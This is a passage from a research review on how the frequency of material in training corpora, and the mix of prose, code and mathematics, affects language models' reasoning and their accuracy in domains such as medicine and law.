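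The researchers also had GPT-4o reword the instruction before each question to make its phrases more or less common in the corpus. Common phrasing raised the trivia score of Pythia 6.9B from 9% to 17% and that of OLMo 7B from 29.8% to 36.4%. In mathematics, all five models scored higher with uncommon phrasing, but only by 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points. These differences are too small to support the paper's advice to make instructions for reasoning tasks less like the training text. Lu and colleagues reworded the mathematics questions rather than the instructions, and found that common words raised scores by about 8 points.

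*Generalization v.s. Memorization* concludes that reasoning depends mainly on generalisation. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) disputes this and reports clear signs of memorised training data even in reasoning tasks. The two findings are compatible if a model can both use a procedure and remember some of the examples it learned the procedure from.

### The documents behind an answer

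Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to look for the training documents that influenced individual answers. They tested two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, each on 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. For reasoning, both models calculated slopes. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger also solved simple equations. The researchers chose types of problem that the models got right at least 80% of the time, so this comparison avoids the weakness of the Pythia one.

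For every question, they ranked 5 million documents by influence and searched the top 500 for the answer. For the reasoning questions, they also counted individual steps found in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

| Found among the most influential documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a factual question (top 500) | 55% of questions | 30% of questions |
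| Answer to a reasoning question (top 500) | Two cases | Never |
| Method for calculating a slope (top 100) | 16 of 20 slope questions | 20 of 20 slope questions |

The larger model's factual figure is probably lower because of harder questions, including the one about the Beinecke Library. The methods for calculating slopes came from just 20 documents, 7 with code and 13 with equations, which turned up repeatedly for different questions. A document that strongly influenced one slope calculation tended to influence the others too. This correlation was mostly absent between factual questions, and between control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. Some of the correlation came from the layout of the steps, but most of it seemed to come from the procedure for calculating a slope.

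Code influenced the reasoning answers far more than its share of the documents would suggest. Material from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming content, was ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the whole sample, and other code was twice as common. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the models' answers less likely.

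These results suggest that the models learned a method from many sources instead of looking up answers. But the problems were very simple, and the sample may have missed rare documents that the models relied on. Ruis and colleagues think it probably didn't, partly because the documents they found were so relevant.

Some of the missing answers were also rare outside the top 500. A search of part of the sample there found steps for 13 of the 20 two-step sums but a complete answer for only one, and it found just three steps for all the slopes and equations combined. The absence of answers from the top 500 is therefore informative for the sums, but much less so for the slopes.

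A later test of the method gives another reason for caution. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts and rules, so they knew which documents had taught each one. EK-FAC, the approximation that Ruis and colleagues used, found 70% of the right documents when one document taught each fact, but only 45% when 50 documents did. For invented rules that sorted objects by their properties, no gradient-based method found more than 32% of the right documents, and plain keyword search did better than all of them.

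Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. When a model gives a token probability p, the gradients of the ordinary loss and of the negative log-odds are related by

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)])

When a model gives a token probability p = 0.99, the gradient of the token's log-probability is only 1% of the gradient of its log-odds, because the two differ by a factor of (1 − p). A trained model is almost certain of the 3 in "7 − 4 = 3", so a document containing this calculation may get a low influence score even if it helped teach the model the answer. Switching to log-odds and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. The same problem affects well-known facts, so it is unclear how much this correction would change the contrast that Ruis and colleagues found.

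Training experiments give more direct evidence that models can carry over something useful from unrelated text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models did better on two commonsense tests if they had first trained on abstract procedural data.

### Joining pieces of text that never appear together

An article about France usually names its capital, and an article about Paris usually describes the city's climate, but few texts describe "the climate of France's capital". A model asked about that climate answers better if it names Paris first. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) argue that written reasoning helps because text is local, meaning that each document covers a few closely related things. The overlaps between documents let a model connect things it has never seen together.

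Suppose some documents discuss which coastal towns have harbours, and others discuss which towns with harbours have fish markets. Of the coastal towns, 90% have a harbour. Of the towns with a harbour, 80% have a fish market, compared with 10% of those without. If being on the coast makes no further difference once the harbour is taken into account, then

P(market | coast) = P(market | harbour) · P(harbour | coast) + P(market | no harbour) · P(no harbour | coast)

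= 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

A model can learn both links without reading anything about fish markets in coastal towns. Prystawski and colleagues prove that going through the middle step helps an idealised learner that trains only on neighbouring pairs and leans slightly towards even guesses. If this learner directly answers a yes-or-no question about two things it has never seen together, it gives a probability of 50%. Its answer through the middle step is a mixture of the true probability and an even guess. If the true probability makes up 70% of the mixture, the answer here is 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 50% = 66%, which is much closer than 50% to the true 73%.

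They then trained small language models on ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables. Every training sample listed a group of variables that directly or indirectly affected each other, and certain strongly related pairs never appeared in the same sample. The models estimated one member of such a pair from the other much more accurately if they first generated values for other variables, and they usually picked useful variables without help. These intermediate steps made little difference when each sample listed nearly all the variables, and they did not lead to accurate answers when the groups had little to do with which variables affected each other.

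In that last case, the models' direct answers were close to the overall frequency of each value. If 30% of all towns had a fish market, such a model would estimate about 30% for coastal towns too. This frequency shortcut appeared because the training text contained no reliable links for the models to reason with. Models that had seen two variables together many times didn't need reasoning steps and answered directly with almost no error.

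Frequency also affects reasoning because a model has to recall the facts it connects. If a model recalls each of two facts 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it recalls both 81% of the time. If the facts are rare and it recalls each only half the time, it recalls both 25% of the time. A question can therefore be hard because its facts are rare, even when the reasoning that connects them is trivial.

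### Few steps, many solutions

Locality also reduces the number of examples a model needs. If a solution has ten stages with three possible states at each, and any state can follow any other, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible solutions but only 9 × 9 = 81 different steps from one stage to the next. If each step depends only on the current state, a model that has learned the 81 steps can produce solutions it has never seen.

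Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, prove a general version of this. With E different steps, random training solutions cover all but a share ε of the possible solutions after an expected number of at most

E/ε

examples. A solution counts as covered if each of its steps occurs in at least one example. With 81 steps and ε = 0.05, this comes to 1,620 examples, under 3% of the 59,049 solutions. In larger artificial tasks, small models learned to reproduce more than 95% of the solutions after training on as few as one in 100 billion of them. For this kind of task, the frequency of a whole problem in the training text hardly matters, but every step has to appear.

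Whether a model can benefit from a solution depends on how the solution is written. Nadgir and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One version of the model listed only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides". Another also wrote out the new equation after each operation, so that it could choose the next operation without referring to earlier steps.

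| Training solutions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 56.4% |
| Operations only | 58.7% |
| Operations and the current equation | 97.3% |

Listing only the operations was hardly better than giving no working. When the researchers introduced no errors, the version that wrote out each equation never reached a correct answer through wrong steps, whereas 16.6% of the operations-only version's correct answers had faulty working. But when the researchers replaced the model's next operation with a random one 30% of the time, the version that wrote out equations got fewer than half as many answers right as the operations-only version. It relied on the latest equation and so tended to carry errors forward, while the operations-only version often gave the right answer regardless of its working.

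Two much larger models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, also reason locally to some extent. When they could see only the question and the most recent part of their own working (about a tenth of its usual length), both kept roughly 90% of their normal accuracy on school mathematics and 80% on harder competition problems. On graduate-level science questions, the smaller model kept 65% and the larger one 80%. In mathematics, a random selection of earlier tokens was nearly useless as a substitute for the recent ones. Because this experiment used text that the models wrote, it does not show how local the reasoning in their training corpora was, or whether post-training taught them to write this way.

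### Languages that no corpus contains

Researchers can use an invented language to test a procedure that can't have been common in the training text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described such languages to GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, and ran Qwen3 both with and without written reasoning. The prompts gave rules but no example of a correct output, and each model attempted each task 50 times.

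In the hardest task, the models had to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." into digits and punctuation marks. An 8 stood for "cat", a 0 separated words, an exclamation mark expressed a positive feeling, and about 14 more rules covered things like gender, possession and tense. An easier task used letters, and its rules included swapping the endings for past, present and future.

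The researchers used the infini-gram index to look up the most likely next token in eight training corpora for 12 versions of the two tasks' prompts and partial answers. In 11 of the 12 versions, none of the corpora gave a token that appeared anywhere in the rest of the correct answer. In the twelfth, one corpus gave such a token, but in the wrong place. A model that only chose the most common next token in its training text would therefore fail.

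That check concerns the correct answers, but most of the models' answers were wrong. With written reasoning, Qwen3 occasionally produced a perfect translation. On the digit task, its typical answer scored 0.65 out of 1 for similarity to the correct one. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0.

A simpler task shows more clearly that instructions can outweigh familiar patterns. The researchers gave GPT-4o a list of letter pairs that are very rare in English, such as "qw", and told it to write a story in a language built from them. Those pairs typically made up 57% of the letter pairs in its output. When they gave it the same list but asked for an ordinary English story, the figure was 0.2%, so the model was not merely repeating what the prompt contained.

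Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that language models go beyond superficial text statistics, and even a few perfect translations show that some do. The researchers acknowledge that the study doesn't rule out more abstract statistical patterns. Looking up exact phrases only crudely approximates what a model can learn from a corpus. The sharp drop in performance from letters to digits suggests that familiarity still matters. The two tasks had similar numbers of rules, but the digit task gave the models almost no ordinary words, spaces or punctuation to work with.

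### What to count

Studies of frequency count very different things, and the choice affects the conclusion. For the slope through (1, 2) and (3, 8), a researcher could count any of the following:

| Unit | What to count |
|---|---|
| Term | Occurrences of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 8 |
| Fact | Documents that give the slope for these two points |
| Task | Documents that calculate the slope of any line |
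| Procedure | Documents that subtract two pairs of numbers and divide one result by the other, whatever they call it |

Razeghi and colleagues counted the terms in their arithmetic questions, and McCoy and colleagues estimated how common whole tasks are. Wang and colleagues came closest to counting facts, by counting pairs made of a phrase from the question and a phrase from the answer. This works well for trivia, where the model has to know exactly that link. It is a poor measure for school mathematics, because the names and numbers in a word problem have little to do with the method for solving it. A model's success in mathematics could depend heavily on how often its corpus shows the method, and counting phrase pairs would not detect this.

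The evidence therefore supports only the claim that reasoning depends less than factual recall on how often a particular question and answer appear in the training text. The frequency of a procedure may still matter, but none of these studies counted procedures across a whole corpus. Doing so would be very hard, because a search for the slope formula misses the same calculation written with other variable names, and a search by influence finds few of the documents that teach a rule.

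It is also hard to tell when two examples show the same procedure. GPT-4 could usually decode ciphers with a shift of 3 but hardly ever those with a shift of 2, so these were evidently separate tasks for the model, each with its own frequency. Nadgir and colleagues found a similar effect when they disguised the repeated steps in their artificial data by recoding the tokens differently in each part of a solution. The underlying steps were the same, but the models needed more examples, roughly as many as if each recoded step were new.

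The right unit for measuring frequency can also differ between models. If a model has learned one method for all 25 possible shifts, as Claude 3 had perhaps begun to do, the frequency of any single shift should no longer predict its errors.

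## What changing the mix of prose, code and mathematics does

Researchers can easily change how much code or mathematics a corpus contains, whereas counting every demonstration of a procedure in it is very hard. They can train the same model on several mixtures and compare its scores across subjects. They usually keep the total amount of text fixed, so each comparison measures the combined effect of adding text from one source and removing text from another.

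### More code and fewer web pages

Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures. They combined each of three collections of web pages with code and reference text, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, in three proportions:

| Web pages | Code | Reference text |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 25% | 10% |
| 45% | 35% | 20% |
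| 25% | 45% | 30% |

The paper reports 12 billion training tokens for the smaller model and 52 billion for the larger, but the batch size and number of steps it lists would come to about 210 billion for both.

In the larger model, accuracy on two tests of physical common sense fell as the share of code rose. The correlation was −0.94 for HellaSwag, which covers how descriptions of everyday scenes continue, and −0.77 for PIQA, which covers how to do things with ordinary objects. (A caption in the same paper gives −0.80 for HellaSwag at this size.) Scores on some other tests tended to rise with the share of code. The correlation was 0.51 for questions about social situations, 0.35 for yes-or-no questions about the world, and 0.73 for the average science score after instruction tuning.

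With only nine mixtures, a correlation is statistically significant only beyond about ±0.67. The declines in physical common sense reach that threshold, but the gains on social and yes-or-no questions don't. The science result also reaches it, but with 20 tests, two model sizes and two training stages, a few correlations of that size would turn up by chance.

The declines also can't be attributed to any one source, because every 10 points of extra code came with 10 points of extra reference text and 20 points fewer web pages. A correlation of −0.94 with code is therefore also a correlation of +0.94 with web pages. Fan and colleagues suggest that code hurts performance because it doesn't describe physical interactions, but the declines may instead have come from training on fewer of the web pages that do.

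Several effects changed with model size. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation with code went from 0.12 in the smaller model to −0.68 in the larger. Replacing lightly filtered web pages with educational ones raised the average score on tests of this kind by 5.0 points at 240 million parameters but lowered it by 4.4 at 1 billion. It raised science scores at both sizes, by 2.1 and 2.5 points respectively.

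### Code or structured reasoning

Earlier studies reported that training on code improves reasoning in general. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Aryabumi and colleagues that found the best overall results when about 25% of the corpus was code. But Aryabumi and colleagues counted markup languages such as HTML and Markdown as code, and documents in those languages contain a lot of ordinary prose.

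Zhao and colleagues sorted a corpus of 10 trillion tokens more strictly. Pure code meant programs without comments or explanations, and text that mixed code with explanations formed a separate group. They trained models on the full mix, on the mix without pure code and on the mix without mathematics, each time filling the gap with more of everything else. Training lasted 24,000 steps, so each model can have seen only a small part of the corpus. These are the scores at 5 billion parameters:

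| Test | Full mix | Without pure code | Without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average | 45.1 | 46.6 | 26.7 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 38.0 | 45.4 | 11.6 |
| OlympiadBench (harder problems) | 15.6 | 12.9 | 2.7 |
| Programming, average | 35.4 | 23.1 | 34.1 |
| School science | 66.6 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| MMLU | 52.0 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| HellaSwag | 61.6 | 62.8 | 63.0 |

Removing a source from the training data mainly lowered scores on its own subject. The average mathematics score fell by 18 points when mathematical text was removed, and the average programming score fell by 12 when code was removed. Scores on other subjects mostly changed by 1 to 3 points, and many rose, since the models had more of the remaining text to learn from.

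The paper's headline result is that including code lowered mathematics scores by 14.38% in relative terms, apparently in a larger model. In the four models with published raw scores, the average difference was only between 1.3 and 5.0 points. In the headline comparison, code also lowered the OlympiadBench score by 47%, but all four of these models did better on OlympiadBench with code. The evidence that pure code doesn't improve mathematics in general is fairly good, but the evidence that it especially harms performance on hard problems is weak.

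Zhao and colleagues think earlier studies mistook the effect of mixed text for an effect of code. This would fit the influence results of Ruis and colleagues, in which Stack Exchange stood out far more than other code. Code on Stack Exchange usually comes with an explanation. But Zhao and colleagues kept the mixed text in every model's training data, so they did not measure its effect.

One experiment replaced some of the ordinary mathematics in the training text with mathematics documents laid out like programs, keeping the total share of mathematics unchanged. A simple classifier, trained to tell code from prose, selected these documents. They had far more indentation and more explicit steps than usual, and were about five times as long. The average mathematics score rose by 17.56% in relative terms. Scores on the MATH competition problems rose by 23.17%, but scores on the easier GSM8K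 school problems fell by 6.29%. Programming scores hardly changed.

The type of mathematical text therefore matters as well as its share. It is less clear whether the structure itself helped, because the longer documents may have contained more reasoning.

### How much worked reasoning helps

In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly varied the share of worked solutions in the training data. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, divided between mathematical web pages and worked solutions. They measured its loss on the written solutions to GSM8K problems, where lower is better.

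| Share of worked solutions | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.785 |
| 10% | 1.613 |
| 20% | 1.608 |
| 30% | 1.674 |
| 50% | 1.768 |
| 80% | 2.148 |
| 100% | 7.513 |

Raising the share of worked solutions from zero to 10% produced nearly all the benefit. At 50% the benefit had almost disappeared, and the model trained only on worked solutions did far worse than the one trained on none. Repetition explains at least part of this decline. The set has only 277 million tokens, so the model went through it about 7 times at a share of 20% and 36 times at 100%. When the researchers made more of the set available without changing the total amount of training text, the best share rose, so it might be well above 20% with a much larger supply of solutions.

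Introducing the worked solutions later in training did not lower the loss. In runs of 10,000 steps where solutions made up 20% of the text overall, the loss was 1.744 when solutions were introduced at the start, 1.771 when they were introduced at step 4,000, and 2.411 when they were introduced at step 8,000. The first two losses are close, and the last run had to train only on solutions for its final 2,000 steps. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence against the common practice of adding reasoning text in midtraining, especially because it measured a very small model's loss and not whether its answers were correct.

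Worked solutions also compete with other text because they use only some of the facts a model needs. Huang and colleagues studied this in an artificial world where each fact links two things, as in "Ann's manager is Ben", and a question may require a chain of such facts. Every fact appeared on its own, but a fraction q of them never appeared in a worked chain. For a simplified model and chains of L steps, they proved that the best weight for single facts in training is close to

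β = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L(1 − q)

If 30% of the facts are missing from the reasoning chains, the predicted best weight for plain facts is about 54% with two-step chains and 60% with four-step chains. Longer chains therefore need a larger share of plain facts. In experiments with small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, a mixture of facts and chains beat either one alone on questions that used the missing facts. The best mixture followed the predicted trend, with a few exceptions.

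### Thresholds for learning facts

A model can also learn almost nothing from a source until that source's share of the training text passes a threshold. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with invented short biographies, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. After training on 32 billion tokens, a model with 70 million parameters had learned almost nothing from 320,000 biographies if they made up 25% of the text or less. Accuracy rose steadily only once the share passed 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained with 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost nothing when they made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of the details when they made up 40%.

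Longer training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the training mix, the smaller model's accuracy was still close to zero after 512 billion tokens, in which each biography appeared about 3,000 times.

The explanation given by Gu and colleagues is that a model has limited capacity, and training uses it wherever it lowers the loss most. Suppose the biographies make up a share r of the text, and each fact accounts for a share p of the biographies. Using one more bit of capacity to store facts lowers the average loss by about r · p. On web text, the loss of a model with capacity M is roughly C + A/M^α, where C, A and α are constants, so one more bit lowers the average loss by (1 − r) · αA/M^(α+1). Storing the facts is worthwhile only if

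r · p > (1 − r) · αA/M^(α+1)

A small model still has many common patterns of web text to learn, and learning these lowers the loss more than storing rare facts does. In a larger model, learning the remaining patterns lowers the loss less, so storing rarer facts becomes worthwhile. When Gu and colleagues varied how often different biographies appeared, the minimum frequency at which a model learned them was inversely proportional to about M^1.15, where M is model size. On that estimate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

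Deleting facts from the training data can increase the number a model learns. The 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing from the full set of biographies. Its accuracy rose to 37% when the researchers randomly removed half of them and kept the biographies' total share of the training data fixed, so that the rest appeared twice as often.

Gu and colleagues also tested a reasoning task, calculating slopes. They took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every document containing the word "slope" with clean examples of the calculation, and varied the collection's share of the training corpus. Accuracy on new slope problems jumped once that share passed a threshold, as it had for facts. The points in each problem came from 99 million possible combinations, so the models could hardly have memorised the answers. Unlike the counting and tracing studies, this experiment changed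 how often a procedure appeared in training and showed that this frequency matters, at least in small models.

Models probably don't start learning all the facts in an ordinary source at once. Facts in Wikipedia differ in how often they appear and how hard they are to learn, so they would cross their thresholds at different points. Gu and colleagues found that larger base models in the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families could generally answer questions about less popular subjects, although the researchers measured popularity by Wikipedia page views instead of counts in the training text.

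### Knowledge, code and model size

Facts and code also differ in whether a model benefits more from additional parameters or additional text. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so the smallest compute budget in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) could train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens.

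Roberts and colleagues trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets and measured their loss on the correct answers to 19 sets of questions. For the same amount of compute, the best model for knowledge questions was larger and trained on less text than the best model for code.

This might have happened only because the researchers' usual mix was 58% knowledge-rich text and 20% code. To test this, they varied knowledge-rich text from 22% to 85% and code from 11% to over 80% at the smallest budget. Raising either share lowered the loss on the matching questions, more clearly for code, and made larger models the better choice. But even at equal shares, knowledge questions favoured larger models than code did. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, which would make sense if many facts are as arbitrary as birthdays.

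As the ratio of code to knowledge-rich text rose, the loss on general web pages rose steadily and the loss on a separate collection of code fell, so no mixture was best for both. But Roberts and colleagues used code as a stand-in for reasoning, and other kinds of reasoning may behave differently.

### Training on abstract rules first

Some researchers begin training with sequences of symbols arranged by a simple rule, which contain no facts. In *Procedural Pretraining*, such sequences made up the first 0.1% to 0.3% of the training data. Models with up to 1.3 billion parameters then reached the same loss with 55% of the usual amount of natural language, 67% of the code or 86% of the informal mathematics.

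The choice of rule matters a lot. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained tiny two-layer models on one rule and then on a separate task. The table shows average accuracy on three of the tasks.

| First training | Looking up an item in a list | Adding numbers written backwards | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
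| None | 11.3% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
| Nested brackets, 4 types | 98.3% | 35.7% | 56.3% |
| Nested brackets, 8 types | 93.6% | 48.9% | 98.7% |
| Copying a sequence | 18.8% | 42.7% | 19.9% |
| Removing repeated symbols | 18.9% | 44.6% | 93.5% |
| Cellular automaton (cells updated by a fixed rule) | 10.5% | 91.1% | 76.9% |

Matching a closing bracket to its opening one requires finding an earlier symbol, which may be why training on brackets helped models so much with looking things up. But it made them much worse at addition, and training on four types of bracket also made them worse at sorting. Shinnick and colleagues have no general explanation for which rules help which tasks. For multiplication, first training on some of the rules helped more than first training on ordinary web text.

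The effect of abstract data also depends on when it is used, according to *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026). Small language models were trained for the first 1% of training on a stack task, in which the last item added is the first removed. Their scores on questions that require several facts rose by up to 3.9 points. A queue task, in which the first item added is the first removed, did not produce the same gains. Mixing the abstract data with ordinary text was far less effective than putting it first, and adding it after pretraining had no benefit.

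In the largest experiment, Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. Their main warm-up used brackets that must all close but need not be nested. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, it raised the average score on ten general tests by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and data mixture. The average gain in those nine was 1.6 points. An equally long warm-up on ordinary text made little difference. One 3-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher after 63 billion tokens with the bracket warm-up than after 84 billion without it. The gain shrank to 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters, though that model was also trained on less text for its size.

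A warm-up on removing repeated symbols had helped tiny models sort, but it lowered the scores of the 3-billion-parameter models by 7.2 points on average. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a useful rule must require the model to find a particular earlier position, whereas removing repeats requires only a record of which symbols have appeared. The bracket warm-up improved recall of earlier words in all 12 combinations but had no consistent effect on grammar. It also brought no gain with the OLMo 3 mixture at 3 billion parameters, and the researchers could not identify why.

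The gain from the warm-up stayed at about 2 points when the share of mathematics in another mixture was raised from 1.3% to 17%. Removing all web text, which left only code and mathematics, reduced the gain to 0.2 points.

### The relationship between share and ability

None of these experiments suggests that a model's ability in a subject rises in proportion to the subject's share of the training text. The threshold results may explain this, because repeating a fact or procedure helps little until it is common enough to learn, and helps little again once the model has learned it. A subject contains many facts and procedures with different thresholds, so a model's average score would rise gradually as the subject's share grows and then level off.

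How much performance drops in other subjects would depend on what the added text replaces. A subject that still has plenty of text should lose only a few points, as in most of the comparisons by Zhao and colleagues, but the drop could be much larger if many of its facts fall below their thresholds. No experiment has yet tested this account across whole subjects.

The percentages of prose, code and mathematics that work best for small models are unlikely to work best for large ones. Larger models can learn rarer facts, and Fan and colleagues saw some effects reverse between 240 million and 1 billion parameters.

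## Whether gaps between domains follow from how often a domain appears

Adding enough clean examples of slope calculations to a small model's corpus made the model good at slopes. Frequency might also explain gaps between whole domains. A model might write good code but misdiagnose rare diseases simply because its corpus contains a lot of code and very little about rare diseases.

In the strongest version of this frequency explanation, the same curve relates the amount of text about a domain to a model's accuracy in it for every domain. Less text would always mean lower accuracy, equal amounts of text would mean equal accuracy, and adding enough text to a weak domain would close the gap. In a weaker version, frequency still matters, but each domain has its own curve because some subjects need more text than others. Two domains that the corpus covers equally could then still differ in accuracy.

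### Languages and branches of linguistics

*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, on multiple-choice questions made from a database of 192 grammatical features in 2,660 languages. One question asks whether a language has a single word for both "hand" and "arm". GPT-4o did best, with an average of 36.7% correct. Guessing would give 23.4%, and always choosing the most common answer to each question would give 53.9%.

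The researchers then compared accuracy in nine branches of linguistics, such as phonology (the study of sounds) and word order, with the average number of Google hits for the names of the features in each branch. The correlation was 0.715 for GPT-4o, 0.571 for Gemma and 0.045 for Llama. With only nine branches, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and only GPT-4o's does. Hits for a feature's name are also a rough proxy, because each question asked about a feature in a particular language, and the hits don't show how many pages cover that combination.

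Answers in some branches are also easier to guess. GPT-4o's accuracy was among its highest on vocabulary, but compared with a baseline that always chooses the most common answer, it did best on nominal categories (3% below the baseline) and much worse on nominal syntax (47% below). The correlation with Google hits used accuracy without adjusting for this baseline, so differences in how easy the answers are to guess may account for part of the correlation.

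The amount of available text explains differences in accuracy between languages better than differences between branches of linguistics. In a sample of 100 well-described languages, the rank correlation between accuracy and a six-level scale of digital resources was 0.73 for GPT-4o, 0.71 for Llama and 0.60 for Gemma. Llama's accuracy did not follow the amount of text across branches of linguistics. GPT-4o answered 69.8% of the questions about English correctly and 25.4% of those about Maricopa, a Native American language. Arčon and colleagues also describe a test by Jumelet and colleagues in which models' grammatical accuracy in 101 languages correlated strongly with how common each language is in a large archive of web pages.

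Models may be more accurate on some languages partly because they use a shortcut, treating every language as if it worked like English. This would help them with languages similar to English even if their training corpus contained no descriptions of those languages. Similarity to English was the third-best predictor of accuracy, after the size of a language's Wikipedia and its digital resources.

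### Medical abbreviations

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, asked models what abbreviations in clinical notes stand for, and counted how often those abbreviations appear in the models' own training corpora. Counting them is difficult because "CA", for example, can mean cancer or California. So the researchers had GPT-4o check up to 500 documents for each abbreviation and estimated how many used it in the medical sense.

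Across 147 pairs of abbreviations and meanings, accuracy correlated with these estimates at 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 for raw counts. The better counts correlated more strongly with accuracy, as one would expect if frequency affects accuracy.

The researchers also built a test of 100 abbreviations from hospital discharge notes. The table compares how often some of them appear in those notes and in Dolma, the corpus used to train an early OLMo model.

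| Abbreviation | Meaning | Documents in Dolma (estimate) | Uses in hospital notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HKS | heel-knee-shin test | 1 | 6,457 |
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 12 | 10,766 |
| ppx | prophylaxis | 594 | 20,231 |
| AFIB | atrial fibrillation | 111,475 | 82,950 |
| GBM | glioblastoma | 204,479 | 1,824 |

The correlation between the two sets of counts was 0.15, which is not statistically significant. A corpus can therefore contain plenty of medicine but almost none of the language doctors use at work. Researchers write a lot about glioblastoma, a brain cancer, but AVSS, shorthand for a patient with no fever, hardly ever appears in published text. Of the models Jia and colleagues compared, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet got AVSS right.

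Adding the missing text helped. Further training that included hospital notes raised a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 from 61% to 84% on the hospital abbreviations. Some of the notes came from the same collection as the test, so this gain is close to a best case. Other models given extra medical training gained less or nothing. One version of Llama 2 70B rose from 73% to 81%, while a version of Llama 3 70B fell from 83% to 80%.

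### Rare diseases

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 patient records that listed findings such as seizures or short stature, and asked for the five likeliest diseases. When the disease affects at least 1 in 100,000 people, eight small open models ranked the correct disease first about 40% of the time. For rarer diseases, none did so in more than 4.6% of cases. A few diseases supply many of the records, and accuracy falls by a factor of two to six if each disease counts equally.

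Larger models did better on the rarest group. DeepSeek V4 Pro put the right disease first in 18.6% of cases, or 22.4% when it reasoned before answering. On the cases it answered both ways, reasoning added only 1.9 points.

A disease that few people have may still appear in many documents, so Jiang and colleagues also compared common and rare diseases that appear about equally often in text. The gap in accuracy remained almost unchanged. This contradicts the claim that frequency in text fully explains the gap, but they found too few matching pairs to rule out an effect of training text.

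Their other comparison suggests that the rarest cases are hard in themselves. A look-up program that matched each patient's findings against profiles of 8,553 diseases ranked the right disease first in 25.6% of the rarest cases, which is not reliably better than the large models. The program had a profile for every disease, so it could not fail merely because a disease seldom appears in text. Its errors may have occurred because the listed findings fit several diseases or the profiles were incomplete.

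Models also miss many rare diseases in real clinical notes. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that open models in *MIMIC-RD* (2026) failed to predict about 60% of the rare diseases, even when the prompt included the relevant findings. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, four models did well on a common lung disease and much worse on a rare disease that affects several parts of the body. The paper attributes the gap to both training data and the difficulty of combining such varied signs, but a comparison of two diseases cannot separate these causes.

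Adding text about rare diseases seems to help. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes RaDaR, a 32-billion-parameter model that outperformed the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Its developers added synthetic patient stories built around the signs of rare diseases, and performance rose with the amount added across the range they tested. The stories probably taught the model both the names of more diseases and how to interpret a patient's signs, so the gain may not come from frequency alone.

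A model may not need the same medical text in every language. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025) reports consistent results across ten languages and 4,917 cases. The amount of medical writing must differ a lot among these languages, so the models were probably using knowledge learned in one language to answer in another.

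### Court cases

The main legal evidence is *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), which tested four models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The researchers drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and asked the models questions such as who wrote the opinion and which court decided the case. The models made the fewest errors about Supreme Court cases and the most about cases from district courts, where most federal cases begin.

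The models erred less often on prominent Supreme Court cases, those that other cases cite most. For three of the four models, the error rate fell sharply above the 90th percentile of prominence. The models erred most often on the oldest and newest cases and least often on those from 1953 to 1969.

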